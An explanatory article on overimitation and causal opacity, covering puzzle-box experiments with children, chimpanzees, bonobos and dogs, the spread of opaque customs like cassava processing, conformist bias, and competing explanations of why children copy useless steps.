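# Overimitation and the copying of practices without their reasons

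## What are overimitation and causal opacity?

Overimitation is copying a step even though the learner could tell that it contributes nothing to the result. A practice is causally opaque when its users cannot tell how, or whether, its steps produce the benefit. In both cases, people learn what to do without learning why. Developmental psychologists study overimitation, mostly by showing children how to get a prize out of a puzzle box and including a few unnecessary moves. Causal opacity is of more interest to anthropologists and to researchers in cultural evolution, who study why some customs and techniques spread and others die out. They look for it in recipes, remedies and rituals.

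Horner and Whiten ran the first systematic test of overimitation, on children and chimpanzees, in 2005. Lyons, Young and Keil coined the word in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). By 2018 the literature was large enough for Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues to tabulate 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* (2019).

### Imitation, emulation and the useless step

Suppose an aunt shows her nephew how to get dried beans out of a clear glass jar with a loose screw lid. She taps the lid twice with a wooden spoon, unscrews it and takes out a handful. Then she closes the jar and hands it to him.

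If the boy unscrews the lid the way she did, he is imitating: he copies the demonstrator's actions as well as the result. If he levers the lid off with the spoon handle, he is emulating, which means reproducing the result by any means he finds. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) make the same distinction in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. Both learners want the beans, but only the imitator copies the technique, so a pure emulator has no reason to tap.

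The taps are a causally irrelevant action, a demonstrated step that contributes nothing to the result. Whether a step is irrelevant depends on the goal and on the object. Rapping the lid of a new jar of pickles can help to break the seal, so there the same taps might earn their place. On a loose lid they do nothing, and the boy is in a position to see it. If he taps anyway and then unscrews, he overimitates. (Lyons and colleagues used a similar jar to warm up their three- to five-year-olds. The experimenter tapped it with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, and the children had to pick out the "silly" action.)

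The definition depends on what the learner could perceive, not on what he believes. The boy may think the taps are good manners, or he may have come to believe that they loosen something. He overimitates in both cases, so the definition is neutral between rival explanations of why he does it.

Researchers then have to decide what a child could perceive, which is difficult. Sliding a bolt on the outside of a transparent box looks as if it cannot affect the prize inside, but, as Hoehl and colleagues point out, a child who has grown up with remote controls might reasonably wonder whether it does. One check is to give the box to children who saw no demonstration. When Lyons and colleagues did this, only a small minority touched the irrelevant parts, so the boxes were not too puzzling for the age group. Another check is to ask children about the actions. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation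 Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014), Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton used simple, familiar objects, and 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once. The children who copied such an action later rated it as more irrational than the children who left it out did, so the copiers, at least, could tell that it made little sense.

### Two questions, four cases

Asking whether a step affects the result, and whether the learner can tell, clears up most of the confusion about overimitation and causal opacity. Examples involving jars can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

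| | The learner can tell | The learner cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The step matters** | Unscrewing the lid | Scalding jam jars before filling them, in a household that has never heard of microbes |
| **The step does nothing** | Tapping a loose lid | Stirring the jam only clockwise so that it will keep |

Unscrewing the lid needs no special explanation, and tapping it is overimitation. Scalding the jar is causally opaque. Boiling water kills moulds and bacteria that might otherwise spoil the jam weeks later, but the household sees only a clean jar getting wet. Food treatments that work for reasons their users do not know are causally opaque too. The standard example is cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties can slowly poison people who skip parts of the traditional processing. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, discusses it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016),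 in a chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints in part. He describes steps as causally opaque when "an individual cannot readily infer their functions, interrelationships, or importance".

The clockwise stirring is useless, but the cook has no good way to find out, because jam keeps or spoils for many reasons. Much folk medicine is hard to evaluate for the same reason. *The Agential View of Misfortune* (2024) explains that bad remedies are hard to detect because many patients recover whatever the healer does, some die after the best available treatment, and telling whether a remedy works usually takes controlled experiments on large samples. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) discusses a paradox from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Traditional societies have worked out how to detoxify poisonous plants, which takes evidence from several generations,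 yet they have also kept medical practices that do nothing or do harm.

People who scald and stir clockwise can't tell which step matters, so the survival of an opaque custom is weak evidence that it works. Opacity also doesn't explain every ineffective practice. *The Agential View of Misfortune* denies that it explains belief in sorcery. People who blame sorcery for a death by snakebite know that venom kills, but they want to know why the snake was there just as that man walked by.

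Children's copying of useless steps on puzzle boxes does not by itself show that people keep up their food treatments by blind copying, though many readers of this literature make that inference without noticing. Henrich argues more carefully that where dropping a seemingly unnecessary step can ruin a family's health, people who copy faithfully do better than people who trust their own judgement. He reads the puzzle-box results as a close-up of that same faithful copying. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it assumes, without support from either the boxes or the recipes, that the same disposition is at work when a learner can see that a step is useless and when he cannot tell whether it is.

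*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) reports that chimpanzees copy every demonstrated action about as much as children do when they cannot see how the apparatus works, but tend to drop the useless actions when they can. Copying everything is sensible when the learner cannot tell which actions are necessary. Copying under causal opacity can therefore occur without overimitation.

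The reverse inference is no safer. The nephew may tap the lid because he thinks that is how things are done in his aunt's kitchen. We can infer little from that motive about whether he would keep up a long and tedious food treatment with nobody watching. We also have to ask adult cooks whether they know why they scald the jars. No experiment on children can settle that, because the boy would go on tapping even if the cooks understood the reason very well.

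The two cases are easy to confuse. Hoehl and colleagues open their review with the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations in the hope that their ancestors would send them manufactured goods. The islanders could not see how those goods were produced, so they were copying under causal opacity. The review then moves on to transparent boxes, where the learner can see how the box works.

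### A strict definition and a disputed name

Hoehl and colleagues define overimitation as "imitation of perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of the sequence. The word "perceivably" excludes the half of Horner and Whiten's experiment that used an opaque box, because a child who repeats every move on a box she cannot see into is learning what the object does. Hoehl and colleagues note that some researchers have used the term more loosely and counted such copying as overimitation.

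They also leave out methods that are odd but effective. For example, infants will sometimes switch on a touch-sensitive lamp with their heads after an adult does so, which is unusual but works. Copied speech doesn't count either, because words are entirely conventional and nobody could say which part of a word is irrelevant. The review suggests the term "faithful imitation" for the broader category that includes both useless extra steps and clumsy steps that work.

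Other researchers include a downside in their definitions. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, describe copying so faithful that it makes the task less efficient, and Speidel et al. (2020) speak of actions that are "causally unnecessary and costly". These differences determine which experiments count as studies of overimitation. A high rate of copying is puzzling when the box is transparent, but we would expect it from any sensible learner when the box is opaque.

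"Causal opacity" has a second meaning. Psychologists who study ritual also call an action causally opaque when an observer can see all of it but not how it could produce the intended result. Kapitány and Nielsen, in *The Ritual Stance and the Precaution System*, give the example of crossing one's fingers for luck. They separate this from "goal demotion", where the observer cannot work out why the person is acting. Someone who announces that she is crossing her fingers for luck has supplied the goal but not the mechanism. The aunt's taps on a clear glass jar are therefore opaque in the ritual sense but not in Henrich's, because the boy can tell that they don't help open the jar. Henrich's sense is the one that matters for food treatments.

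One complaint about the term "overimitation", which Hoehl and colleagues credit to Gardiner (2014), is that "over" suggests children add something to what they saw, when in fact they reproduce it very exactly. Gardiner preferred "indiscriminate imitation", and Whiten has used "blanket copying". Henrich also criticises the term, writing that psychologists are notorious for naming behaviour badly and that this behaviour is not particularly shocking anyway.

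The deeper objection is that "over" implies a mistake. Clinking glasses contributes nothing to drinking, but nobody thinks a guest who does it is making a mistake. Similarly, the boy's taps are unnecessary if he only wants the beans, but necessary if he wants to open the jar the way his family does. Hoehl and colleagues accept most of this. They take "over" to mean only more than the task requires, assuming a goal such as getting the prize, and they accept that the behaviour need not be a fault in a child's everyday life. They keep the label because scores of papers already use it. That seems right, provided the reader remembers that the experimenter assumed the goal.

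### Conformist bias and cumulative culture

Real learners see many people, who don't all do the same thing. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt what most people in one's group do. Researchers who model cultural change use the term more strictly, for copying the majority *disproportionately*. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* counts a newcomer as conformist if, when 70% of a group does something, the newcomer takes it up with a probability above 70%. A newcomer who copied one person at random would take it up with a probability of exactly 70% and would have no such bias.

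*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) puts this into a formula. Let *x* be the share of people who tap their jar lids, with everyone else not tapping, and let *f* be the strength of conformity. The chance that a newcomer becomes a tapper is

P(tap) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

With *f* = 1, the chance equals *x*, and the custom stays equally common on average. With *f* = 2 and 60% of people tapping, the chance is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If each new generation learns from the last in this way, tapping rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, 96% and 99.8%. Even a weak bias (*f* = 1.1) eventually spreads the more common habit to everyone, whether or not the habit works.

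Conformist bias and overimitation are separate. Conformist bias affects whose version of a practice a learner adopts when he sees several. Overimitation concerns how much of a single demonstration he copies, so a child can overimitate even with only one demonstrator and no majority to follow.

Following the majority can be a very good rule. For it to work, according to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, each person must do better than chance and people must decide independently. When a custom is opaque, people may not have decided independently. If a hundred households in a village learned to make jam from the same two grandmothers and all stir clockwise, that is not much more evidence for stirring clockwise than two households would provide.

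Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements over generations until the product exceeds what one person could invent. O'Madagain and Tomasello compare it to a ratchet, since each generation keeps the better modifications and starts from there. Definitions vary a good deal, and Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, tried to extract a common core. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022) lists their criteria: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. These criteria don't require the product to exceed what one person could invent, so they are easier to satisfy than the definition above. They do require improvement, so a village's three-hundred-year tradition of tapping jar lids in the same way is not cumulative culture.

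*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) reports that some theorists of cultural evolution think faithful copying may be the foundation of human culture, because it lets children quickly pick up practices they could hardly work out alone. O'Madagain and Tomasello doubt that copying is enough, and stress teaching and the exchange of reasons. In one of their examples, a novice watches an expert gut a fish by squeezing the insides out through a small hole in the neck. The demonstration doesn't show which other fish this works on, and further demonstrations would take endless work to establish that, whereas the expert can simply say "all flatfish can be prepared this way."

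Engineers also often train machine-learning models on demonstrations, using either records of what an expert did in each situation (behavioural cloning) or the outputs of another model (distillation). These data often contain the steps without the reasons for them. Engineers therefore need to know whether the model will reproduce steps that do nothing, and whether it will keep a useful step after the circumstances that made it useful have changed.

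## Do chimpanzees copy less than children?

Chimpanzees copy less than children, mainly when they can see how a puzzle box works. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, which Horner and Whiten (2005) ran at a Ugandan sanctuary and two Scottish nurseries and reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. The few later studies of apes largely agree with it, but findings on dogs are harder to reconcile with it.

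### The box with a useless hole

Horner and Whiten used two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. Each box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. The front hole led to a sloping tube with food at the bottom, and a learner could fish the food out with a metal stick. A stick pushed into the top hole hit a barrier and could not touch the tube.

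A learner could see the barrier stop the stick in the clear box, but in the opaque box, poking the stick into the top hole looked as if it might do something. A black tube and a black plastic wrapper hid the food in both boxes. Otherwise, the chimpanzees might have gone straight to the front of the clear box simply because they could see the food.

A person demonstrated the routine to 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six. The demonstrator hit the bolt three times, pushed or dragged it out and poked the stick into the top hole, then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and took out the food. Each chimpanzee watched this three times before its first turn and once more before each of its next two turns. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, the procedure was repeated with the other box. Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and six with the clear box.

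To measure copying, Horner and Whiten counted every time a learner put the stick into either hole, and worked out what share of those insertions went into the useless one. A learner who ignores the top hole scores 0%, and one who pokes each hole once scores 50%. The score is therefore not the percentage of learners who copied, though it is easy to read it that way. These were the median scores:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
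|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The six chimpanzees that started with the opaque box went from 59% to 6% when they moved to the clear one. The group is small, but the test statistic is the most extreme possible for a group that size, so every animal cut back. The difference between the boxes was there from the first trial, so trial and error doesn't explain it.

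The chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly went on ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque. Horner and Whiten suggest that they had learned how the clear box worked and applied this to the one they couldn't see into. That is plausible, but three of the six animals did poke the top hole more, while the other three didn't change. The overall rise, from 0% to 8%, was not statistically significant, but with only three animals changing, no result could have been.

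The chimpanzees could also copy details. Those who had seen the demonstrator lift the door lifted it a median of 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had seen the demonstrator slide it aside. But most also found a shortcut, which was to poke the stick into the top hole through a small gap behind the bolt without removing the bolt first.

### Did the chimpanzees understand the barrier?

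A chimpanzee might ignore the top hole of the clear box for a reason other than seeing that it is useless. To check, Horner and Whiten gave the same 12 animals two further tests.

The first test was about contact. Two rakes lay on the ground outside the room with their handles poking through the bars. One rake was touching a piece of food, or would catch it when pulled, and the other would miss. The chimpanzee could pull only one. Over ten trials, the median chimpanzee chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their choices got slightly worse as the trials went on, so they had evidently not learned the answer during the test.

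The barrier test came a week later. Two boxes each had a rake in front, and a clear plastic panel blocked the way to one of the two pieces of banana. The chimpanzees' median score was 75% over eight trials, and three made no mistakes.

Together these results make it likely that the chimpanzees skipped the top hole because they could see that the stick wouldn't reach anything. The tests came after the main experiment, so the animals may have learned something about barriers from the clear box. But before their first turn with it, they can't have learned much from it beyond what they saw in the demonstrations. To pass the tests, a chimpanzee needs only the rule that a tool has to touch a thing to move it, not a deep theory of physics.

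### The children kept poking

The children were 16 three- and four-year-olds, and they were free to take the short way. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main experiment, she therefore left the room during each turn. She told the children that she would not be able to see them and that they should do whatever they thought necessary to get the prize, which for them was a sticker. A hidden camera recorded what they did.

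The children still poked the useless hole, and neither the order of the boxes nor their transparency made a significant difference. They also copied almost perfectly the way the demonstrator moved the bolt and the door. After getting the sticker, they typically put the bolt and door back in place before calling the experimenter, which removed any visible trace of what they had done.

The species differed little on the opaque box, at least among learners who started with it, but they differed greatly on the clear box, which is the only one that tests overimitation under the strict definition. The children probably knew which actions were irrelevant and copied them regardless. Horner and Whiten point to other experiments in which children of this age could tell relevant from irrelevant actions, and leave out mistakes that an adult had marked with an "Oops". The difference on the clear box therefore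 doesn't show that chimpanzees understood the box better than the children did.

### How far can we trust the comparison?

A general reluctance to copy people can't explain why the chimpanzees stopped copying when the box was clear, because the same chimpanzees copied the same kind of demonstrator when it was opaque. Such reluctance is a concern because both species watched a human, and chimpanzees may care less than children about what a human does.

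I don't think this fully answers the objection, because the demonstrator's identity may matter most for actions that do nothing. A chimpanzee has a good reason to copy a stranger's useful step, since it gets food that way. Any reason to copy a useless step is probably social, and a chimpanzee may not have that reason when the demonstrator is a human experimenter.

The chimpanzees were also working for food and the children for a sticker, so the chimpanzees may have been in more of a hurry. A child in a nursery loses almost nothing by making a few extra pokes. Hoehl and colleagues argue that a playful experiment with unfamiliar objects puts little pressure on children to be efficient, and that children may assume the game has rules. They add that people also overimitate when they don't know they are in an experiment, so the setting can inflate the children's scores but doesn't fully explain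 them.

The chimpanzees were wild-born, most of them victims of the bushmeat trade, and they lived in a sanctuary with other chimpanzees and took daily trips into the forest. Some researchers think that apes raised closely with humans ("enculturated" apes) become better imitators. Horner and Whiten argue that their chimpanzees were not enculturated, since nobody had trained them to use human objects. If they were somewhat more used to people than wild chimpanzees are, we would expect them to copy a person more, so this doesn't obviously explain their low scores. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) treats enculturated apes as the best case for ape imitation, and counts copying familiar actions with familiar tools among the abilities that they may share with children.

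Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, object that the chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so the experiment could show only that they had learned *where* to poke. The same goes for the children. On this view, the experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees use what they can see of cause and effect, but weaker evidence about whether they copy actions as such.

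### Forty-six bonobos and no copies

Clay and Tennie designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They replaced the poking with gestures that moved nothing, and tested bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Bonobos are also tolerant of each other and very attentive to one another, so they seemed the apes most likely to overimitate.

The demonstrator made two gestures over a small wooden box and then opened it to show the reward. Some learners saw the demonstrator rub the lid with the back of the hand and then twirl a wrist in the air, while others saw a finger trace a cross on the lid and then the groove around the box. After three demonstrations, the learner received an identical-looking box that could not open. The idea was that learners might fall back on the gestures once their usual methods failed.

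None of the 46 bonobos made any of the gestures. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them handed it back to the experimenter, which looked rather like asking for help. Among the three- to five-year-old children, 42 of the 53 who saw gestures copied at least one (79%). None of the 19 children who saw the box opened without gestures produced any. (Clay and Tennie recruited 77 children in all, but five refused to take part.)

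None of the 46 bonobos copied the gestures. If more than about 6% of bonobos copied such gestures under these conditions, a sample of this size would very probably have included at least one that did. The locked box makes the result harder to dismiss, because it gave the bonobos time to exhaust other ways of opening it. The locked box doesn't explain the children's copying, since every child who copied did so before trying to pry it open.

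The bonobos' zero rate of copying doesn't show whether they were unable to copy or didn't want to. The wrist-twirling was unusual enough that they may have found it hard. But Clay had seen bonobos at this sanctuary do the finger-tracing, so lack of interest seems the more likely explanation for those gestures.

Here too a human gave the demonstrations, and she stayed while the learners had their turn, which probably encouraged the children to copy. Clay and Tennie reply that one might expect an observer's presence to encourage apes as well. This seems weak to me, since children have had years of adults checking that they do things properly. Their reply about the demonstrator's species is better, because in two earlier experiments chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee perform an unfamiliar action and none of them copied it. Even so, those experiments are better evidence about whether chimpanzees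 can copy something new than about whether they would repeat a familiar step that does nothing.

Evidence on the other great apes is thinner. Nielsen and Susianto reported in 2010 that they found no overimitation in captive orangutans, which Clay and Tennie count as a replication of the chimpanzee result. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* disputes many other claims of human uniqueness, including claims about helping, sharing food and reading minds, but concedes that there is still no evidence of apes copying actions they could see were irrelevant to a goal.

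The same review gives good reasons not to attribute this to a general inability to copy movements. Some trained apes have copied human actions on command. In one wild community, able-bodied chimpanzees adopted the unusual scratching technique of a companion whose hands had been crippled by a snare. The chimpanzees that adopted it were those that spent the most time with the injured animal.

### Grass in the ear

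Chimpanzees sometimes seem to copy behaviour that gets them nothing. In 2010, a female called Julie at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia began wearing a blade of grass in her ear. Seven others in her group started doing the same, and some continued after she died.

van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*, report a second outbreak in a different group at the same sanctuary. In August 2023 a male called Juma put grass in his ear and left it hanging there. Within a week, four more of the group's eight members were doing it. Later that month Juma began wearing grass in his rectum, and five others followed within six weeks. When three newcomers joined, the one who mixed best with the residents took up the ear habit too. Among the 136 chimpanzees in the sanctuary's other groups, the researchers saw only two with grass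 in their ears, both from Julie's old group, and none with grass in their rectums.

The statistical analysis by van Leeuwen and colleagues strongly favours social learning over each animal inventing the habit for itself. However, it treated every pair of animals in a group as equally connected, so it mainly confirms that the habit was concentrated in one group and can't show who copied whom. The researchers accept that they can't identify the exact form of learning. Seeing others play with grass may have been enough to prompt an animal to fiddle with grass in a similar way.

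The origin of the habit is also uncertain. According to Live Science's *Chimps develop fashion trend by shoving grass in their ears*, keepers at the sanctuary sometimes cleaned their own ears with a blade of grass or a matchstick. The two groups had no contact but shared these keepers, so the researchers suspect that chimpanzees first got the idea from people. The grass might also have relieved an itch, although neither the researchers nor the vets saw any sign of infection or irritation.

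None of this is overimitation in the strict sense, because nobody demonstrated a result that the grass failed to bring about. But it is evidence against the view that chimpanzees copy only for material gain. In Utrecht University's *A pointless fashion trend?*, van Leeuwen suggests that copying a companion may show that you notice and perhaps like that individual. If so, chimpanzees may share some of the social motive often attributed to overimitating children, and the puzzle-box experiments may have been poorly suited to detecting it. The researchers have not yet shown that the chimpanzees who took up the habit benefited socially from it.

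### Dogs copy useless steps too

Dogs make a useful comparison because they are much more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are, but have lived with people for thousands of years. In several experiments, the dog's owner crawls up to two coloured dots on a wall, touches them with their nose, and then slides open a door to reveal food. The dots are well away from the food, so they are hard to mistake for part of the mechanism. Mackie, Trehorel and Huber (2024), in *Watched or not*, summarise earlier findings that dogs copied their owner more than a stranger, and often touched the dots after they had already got the food.

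But dogs are not very good at working out physical causes, and are worse at it than apes, so a dog that touches the dots may think that doing so produces the sausage. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tried to rule this out with 81 pet dogs and a toy ball. The owner crouched in an open box, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose to show the ball inside, and went back to the box. Before seeing this, 25 dogs had practised both actions and could learn that only the bucket yielded a ball. Another 28 saw the demonstration without any practice, and 28 control dogs had neither practice nor a demonstration.

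The scoring was generous. A dog earned one point out of four merely for walking up to the box while looking at it, and it needed all four paws inside for full marks. Leaving out the dogs that only approached gives a stricter picture. The percentages below are the share of one-minute trials in which a dog touched the box or stepped into it:

| | Before getting the ball | After getting the ball |
|---|---|---|
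| Demonstration, no practice | 40% | 4% |
| Demonstration and practice | 19% | 13% |
| Neither | 14% | 0% |

Dogs without practice paid a lot of attention to the box, mostly before they had the ball. Mackie and Huber think that some of them had misunderstood what the box was for. The practised dogs tended to go for the ball first, and before getting it they did not show significantly more interest in the box than the control group. They were more likely than the other dogs to visit the box after they had the ball, when it could no longer help them get anything. Mackie and Huber interpret these later visits as serving a separate, social goal of joining in with what the owner did.

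That may well be right, but the practice sessions muddy the evidence. During practice, the owner and the experimenter had encouraged each dog to step into the boxes. A practised dog might therefore have gone back to the box because people had recently seemed to want it there, and the control dogs had no such history. The control dogs also got the ball less often, so they had fewer chances to do anything afterwards. (They did get it in 51 trials, and did not touch the box after any of them.)

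Dogs rarely copied the full action. Before getting the ball, they put all four paws in the box in about 6% of trials, whether or not they had practised, compared with 4% for control dogs. The demonstration made unpractised dogs much more interested in the box, but it barely affected how often they got fully into it as their owners had.

Dogs also seem to copy useless steps less often than children. Mackie and Huber report that 49% of dogs touched a dot in one earlier study and 59% used a useless lever in another. They compare these figures with 70–80% for Horner and Whiten's children, but that is the share of pokes that went into the wrong hole, not the share of children who copied. A fairer comparison is with the 79% of children who copied at least one of Clay and Tennie's gestures, which is still higher than either figure for dogs.

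### Is overimitation uniquely human?

In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), Tennie said that copying actions with no apparent purpose "appears to be uniquely human". The paper limits this claim to *bodily* overimitation and adds the qualifier "at least in high frequencies".

Whether dogs overimitate depends on the definition. If overimitation means reproducing the demonstrator's movements, a dog that noses at a box has not done it, and humans are the only animals in these studies that clearly have. But the pokes into the top hole by Horner and Whiten's children would not clearly count either, because the children could have copied where to poke and not the movement. If poking the right hole is enough, as it has been in most of this literature, then touching a dot on the wall should be enough too, and some dogs overimitate. It isn't fair to apply the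 looser standard to children and the stricter one to dogs.

I think we can defend only a narrower claim, that humans are the only great apes known to readily copy visibly useless steps. Even this is more a tendency than a fixed trait of the species, since *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that such copying is nearly absent among Aka children in the Congo Basin.

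The dog results also make it harder to treat overimitation as a by-product of advanced intelligence. Chimpanzees are better than dogs at physical reasoning and far more closely related to humans, yet it is dogs that sometimes go back to touch the dots. A more promising explanation is that dogs care a great deal about the particular person they are watching. The ape experiments have barely tested this. Neither Horner and Whiten nor Clay and Tennie let an ape learn from its mother or a close companion, the nearest equivalent to a dog watching its owner.

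## Why do children copy steps they can see are useless?

Suppose the nephew can see that his aunt's jar lid is loose, and taps it anyway. Psychologists have defended four explanations for this. He may think the taps help open the jar. He may think this is how people should open a jar. He may want to please his aunt or be like her. Or he may see her actions as a lesson or a small ceremony, and so repeat all of them.

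The boy taps in every case, so we can't learn his reason by counting taps. Researchers have instead looked at, for example, whether children stop when given a reason to, whether their copying depends on who is in the room, and whether they mind when someone else leaves the step out.

### Do children think the step works?

Lyons and colleagues thought that children overimitate because they mistake the useless step for a necessary one. Children grow up among objects whose workings they can't see, and adults usually have a reason for what they do with those objects. A child who assumes that every deliberate action does something will learn to use a dishwasher much sooner than one who waits to understand how it works. Lyons and colleagues proposed that children make this assumption automatically. According to their proposal, called automatic causal encoding, watching an adult handle an unfamiliar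 object changes what children believe about how it works, even if they can see that one of the steps does nothing.

If that is right, children shouldn't be able to stop copying by trying, whereas a child who copies out of habit or to be sociable should stop fairly easily when the situation calls for it. To test this, Lyons and colleagues gave children several reasons to leave out the useless step.

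Sixty-three children aged three to five first trained on familiar containers, such as the jar and feather, and were praised for picking out the silly steps. The experimenter then took a toy turtle out of unfamiliar, mostly transparent objects, adding a useless step each time, such as removing a bolt or turning a wire cage halfway round. He told the children they could get the turtle out however they wanted, and left the room.

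The odds that a child would operate the useless part were 147 times as high with a demonstration as without one for the bolted box, 22 times as high for the cage and 5 times as high for a third object, a dome. Children who had been best at spotting silly steps in training copied as much as those who had struggled.

The experimenter then pretended the study was over and gave the child a prize. An assistant brought the objects back in, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter said he was worried that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready. Copying did not fall significantly on the cage or the dome. It fell on the bolted box, but children still worked the useless bolt four times as often as children who had never seen a demonstration.

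Finally, the experimenter warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them firmly to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the children who had heard no warning. (Each child had only one of two objects, so the groups were small and the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.)

In a later experiment, from 2011, Lyons and others had children race an orangutan puppet for a reward. The children stuck to the inefficient method and repeatedly lost. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that they were playing fair, although the result looks like strong evidence that they couldn't stop themselves. If the children thought that everyone had to do the steps, including the orangutan, they would have seen skipping them as cheating and would not have done it just because they were losing.

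The best evidence for causal encoding comes from an experiment about physical contact. Even three-month-old babies are surprised when one object seems to move another without touching it. Lyons and colleagues reasoned that children would not believe in a cause that acted without contact, so they built the Igloo, an object in two halves with a removable connector. The experimenter did something useless to one half and took the turtle out of the other. Some of the 29 children saw the halves joined, and the rest saw them apart.

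The demonstrator's actions were the same whether the halves were joined or apart, but the odds of children copying the useless one were about five times as high when the halves were joined. When the halves were apart, children did not perform the useless action significantly more often than a separate group that had seen no demonstration. If children were copying for fun or for company, the gap should not have affected how often they copied.

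Hoehl and colleagues accept that social motives alone have trouble explaining this. They also describe a 2014 experiment by Hoehl, Zettersten and others in which five-year-olds were less likely to copy clapping, or tapping a tool on the hand, than pushing a lever or button on the reward box. Still, the Igloo experiment was small and its main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Besides breaking a causal chain, a gap may also make two objects look less like parts of one game, so a child looking for rules might ignore the far one too.

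The way children turned the cage also suggests that they were thinking about its mechanism. Some had seen the experimenter turn it by a handle that made the job needlessly hard. Of those who copied the useless turn, 78% found an easier grip. This makes sense if they believed that the cage had to end up the other way round. Children performing a ritual would have less reason to change the grip.

The biggest problem for automatic encoding is that children often keep copying useless steps after watching somebody succeed without them. In the 2014 experiment, one adult got a reward using several useless steps, and a second adult then got it without them. Each child then took a turn alone and was free to do anything. If the second adult had ignored the children, they kept using the useless steps. A mistaken belief that the steps were needed could explain this only if it were very hard to change,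 since the children had just seen otherwise. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* raises the same problem, because children in that study copied an action and then rated it as silly.

Children don't always copy as persistently as they did in the turtle experiments. In McGuigan and Robertson's 2015 study, most children of a similar age copied useless steps at first, but the children switched to the efficient method after the researchers declared the experiment over.

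A milder version of the causal explanation, which Whiten and colleagues describe as "copy-all, refine later", is easier to defend. The child copies everything at first and later drops the steps that turn out not to matter. The child only has to be unsure about a step, and there is good evidence that uncertainty plays a part. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copy more when the demonstrator uses the same tool for the useless and the useful step, and that children who have already failed at the task also copy more. A stick that obviously does something in one place might do something in another, and a child who has just failed has good reason to doubt their own judgement.

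### "No, you must do it like this"

In a 2011 study, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson showed three- and five-year-olds a demonstration, then asked what they planned to do when their turn came. Most planned to do both the useful and the useless step. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children could explain well what the useful step was for. But when the researchers asked why they would do the useless one, many said they didn't know, and many were unsure whether they needed it to get the reward.

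A child who had firmly encoded the step as a cause should have been able to say that it helps get the prize out. But a child who says "I don't know" hasn't stated a rule either, and small children may believe things they can't put into words. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* raises two more doubts about the interviews. The children answered the questions before they acted, which may have changed what they did. The analysis also included only children who copied, so it couldn't compare their opinions with those of children who didn't.

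In *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance* (2012), Kenward tested whether children believed a useless step was a rule by having a puppet leave it out. The children criticised the puppet for skipping the step.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, extended the idea in a study of 95 children aged three and five. In one game, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. The clock hand had no connection to the marble or the bell.

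The researchers varied how the experimenter introduced the game. For some children, she first showed what the apparatus could do. Then she said she was going to show them something else, called "daxing", and performed both steps. The other children got no preview. She told them only that she was going to ring the bells, then performed the same two steps. The researchers expected the made-up name to draw attention to the method, and "ring the bells" to draw attention to the goal.

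Each child had a turn, and then a puppet had two. The puppet rotated the clock hand on one turn and skipped that step on the other, and the bell rang both times. The experimenter was in the room but looked away, pretending to write. After each of the puppet's turns, she turned round and asked the child whether it had played correctly. The child then had another go.

Every child copied a useless step in at least one of the three games before the puppet played, and all but one did so afterwards. When the puppet left the step out, children clearly protested 29% of the time, and about half the children did so at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included the step. Most of the clear protests (84%) used the language of rules, as in "No, you must do it like this."

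A child who protests before the bell rings may only be trying to help, believing the puppet has forgotten a necessary step. That can't explain a protest after the bell has rung. Keupp and colleagues therefore counted protests made after the bell separately, and found that these too were more common when the children had learned the game as daxing.

The children's spoken judgements supported the same conclusion, at least among the older children. Five-year-olds said the puppet was wrong when it skipped the step and right when it included it more often than the 25% expected from guessing, however the experimenter had introduced the game. Three-year-olds did not exceed that rate in either version, though they may have had trouble with the question.

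The made-up word explains some of this. The children had learned "daxing" from a demonstration with two steps, so a puppet that did only one of them hadn't really daxed. But the five-year-olds tended to think the puppet had done something wrong even when it said it would ring the bells and then rang them.

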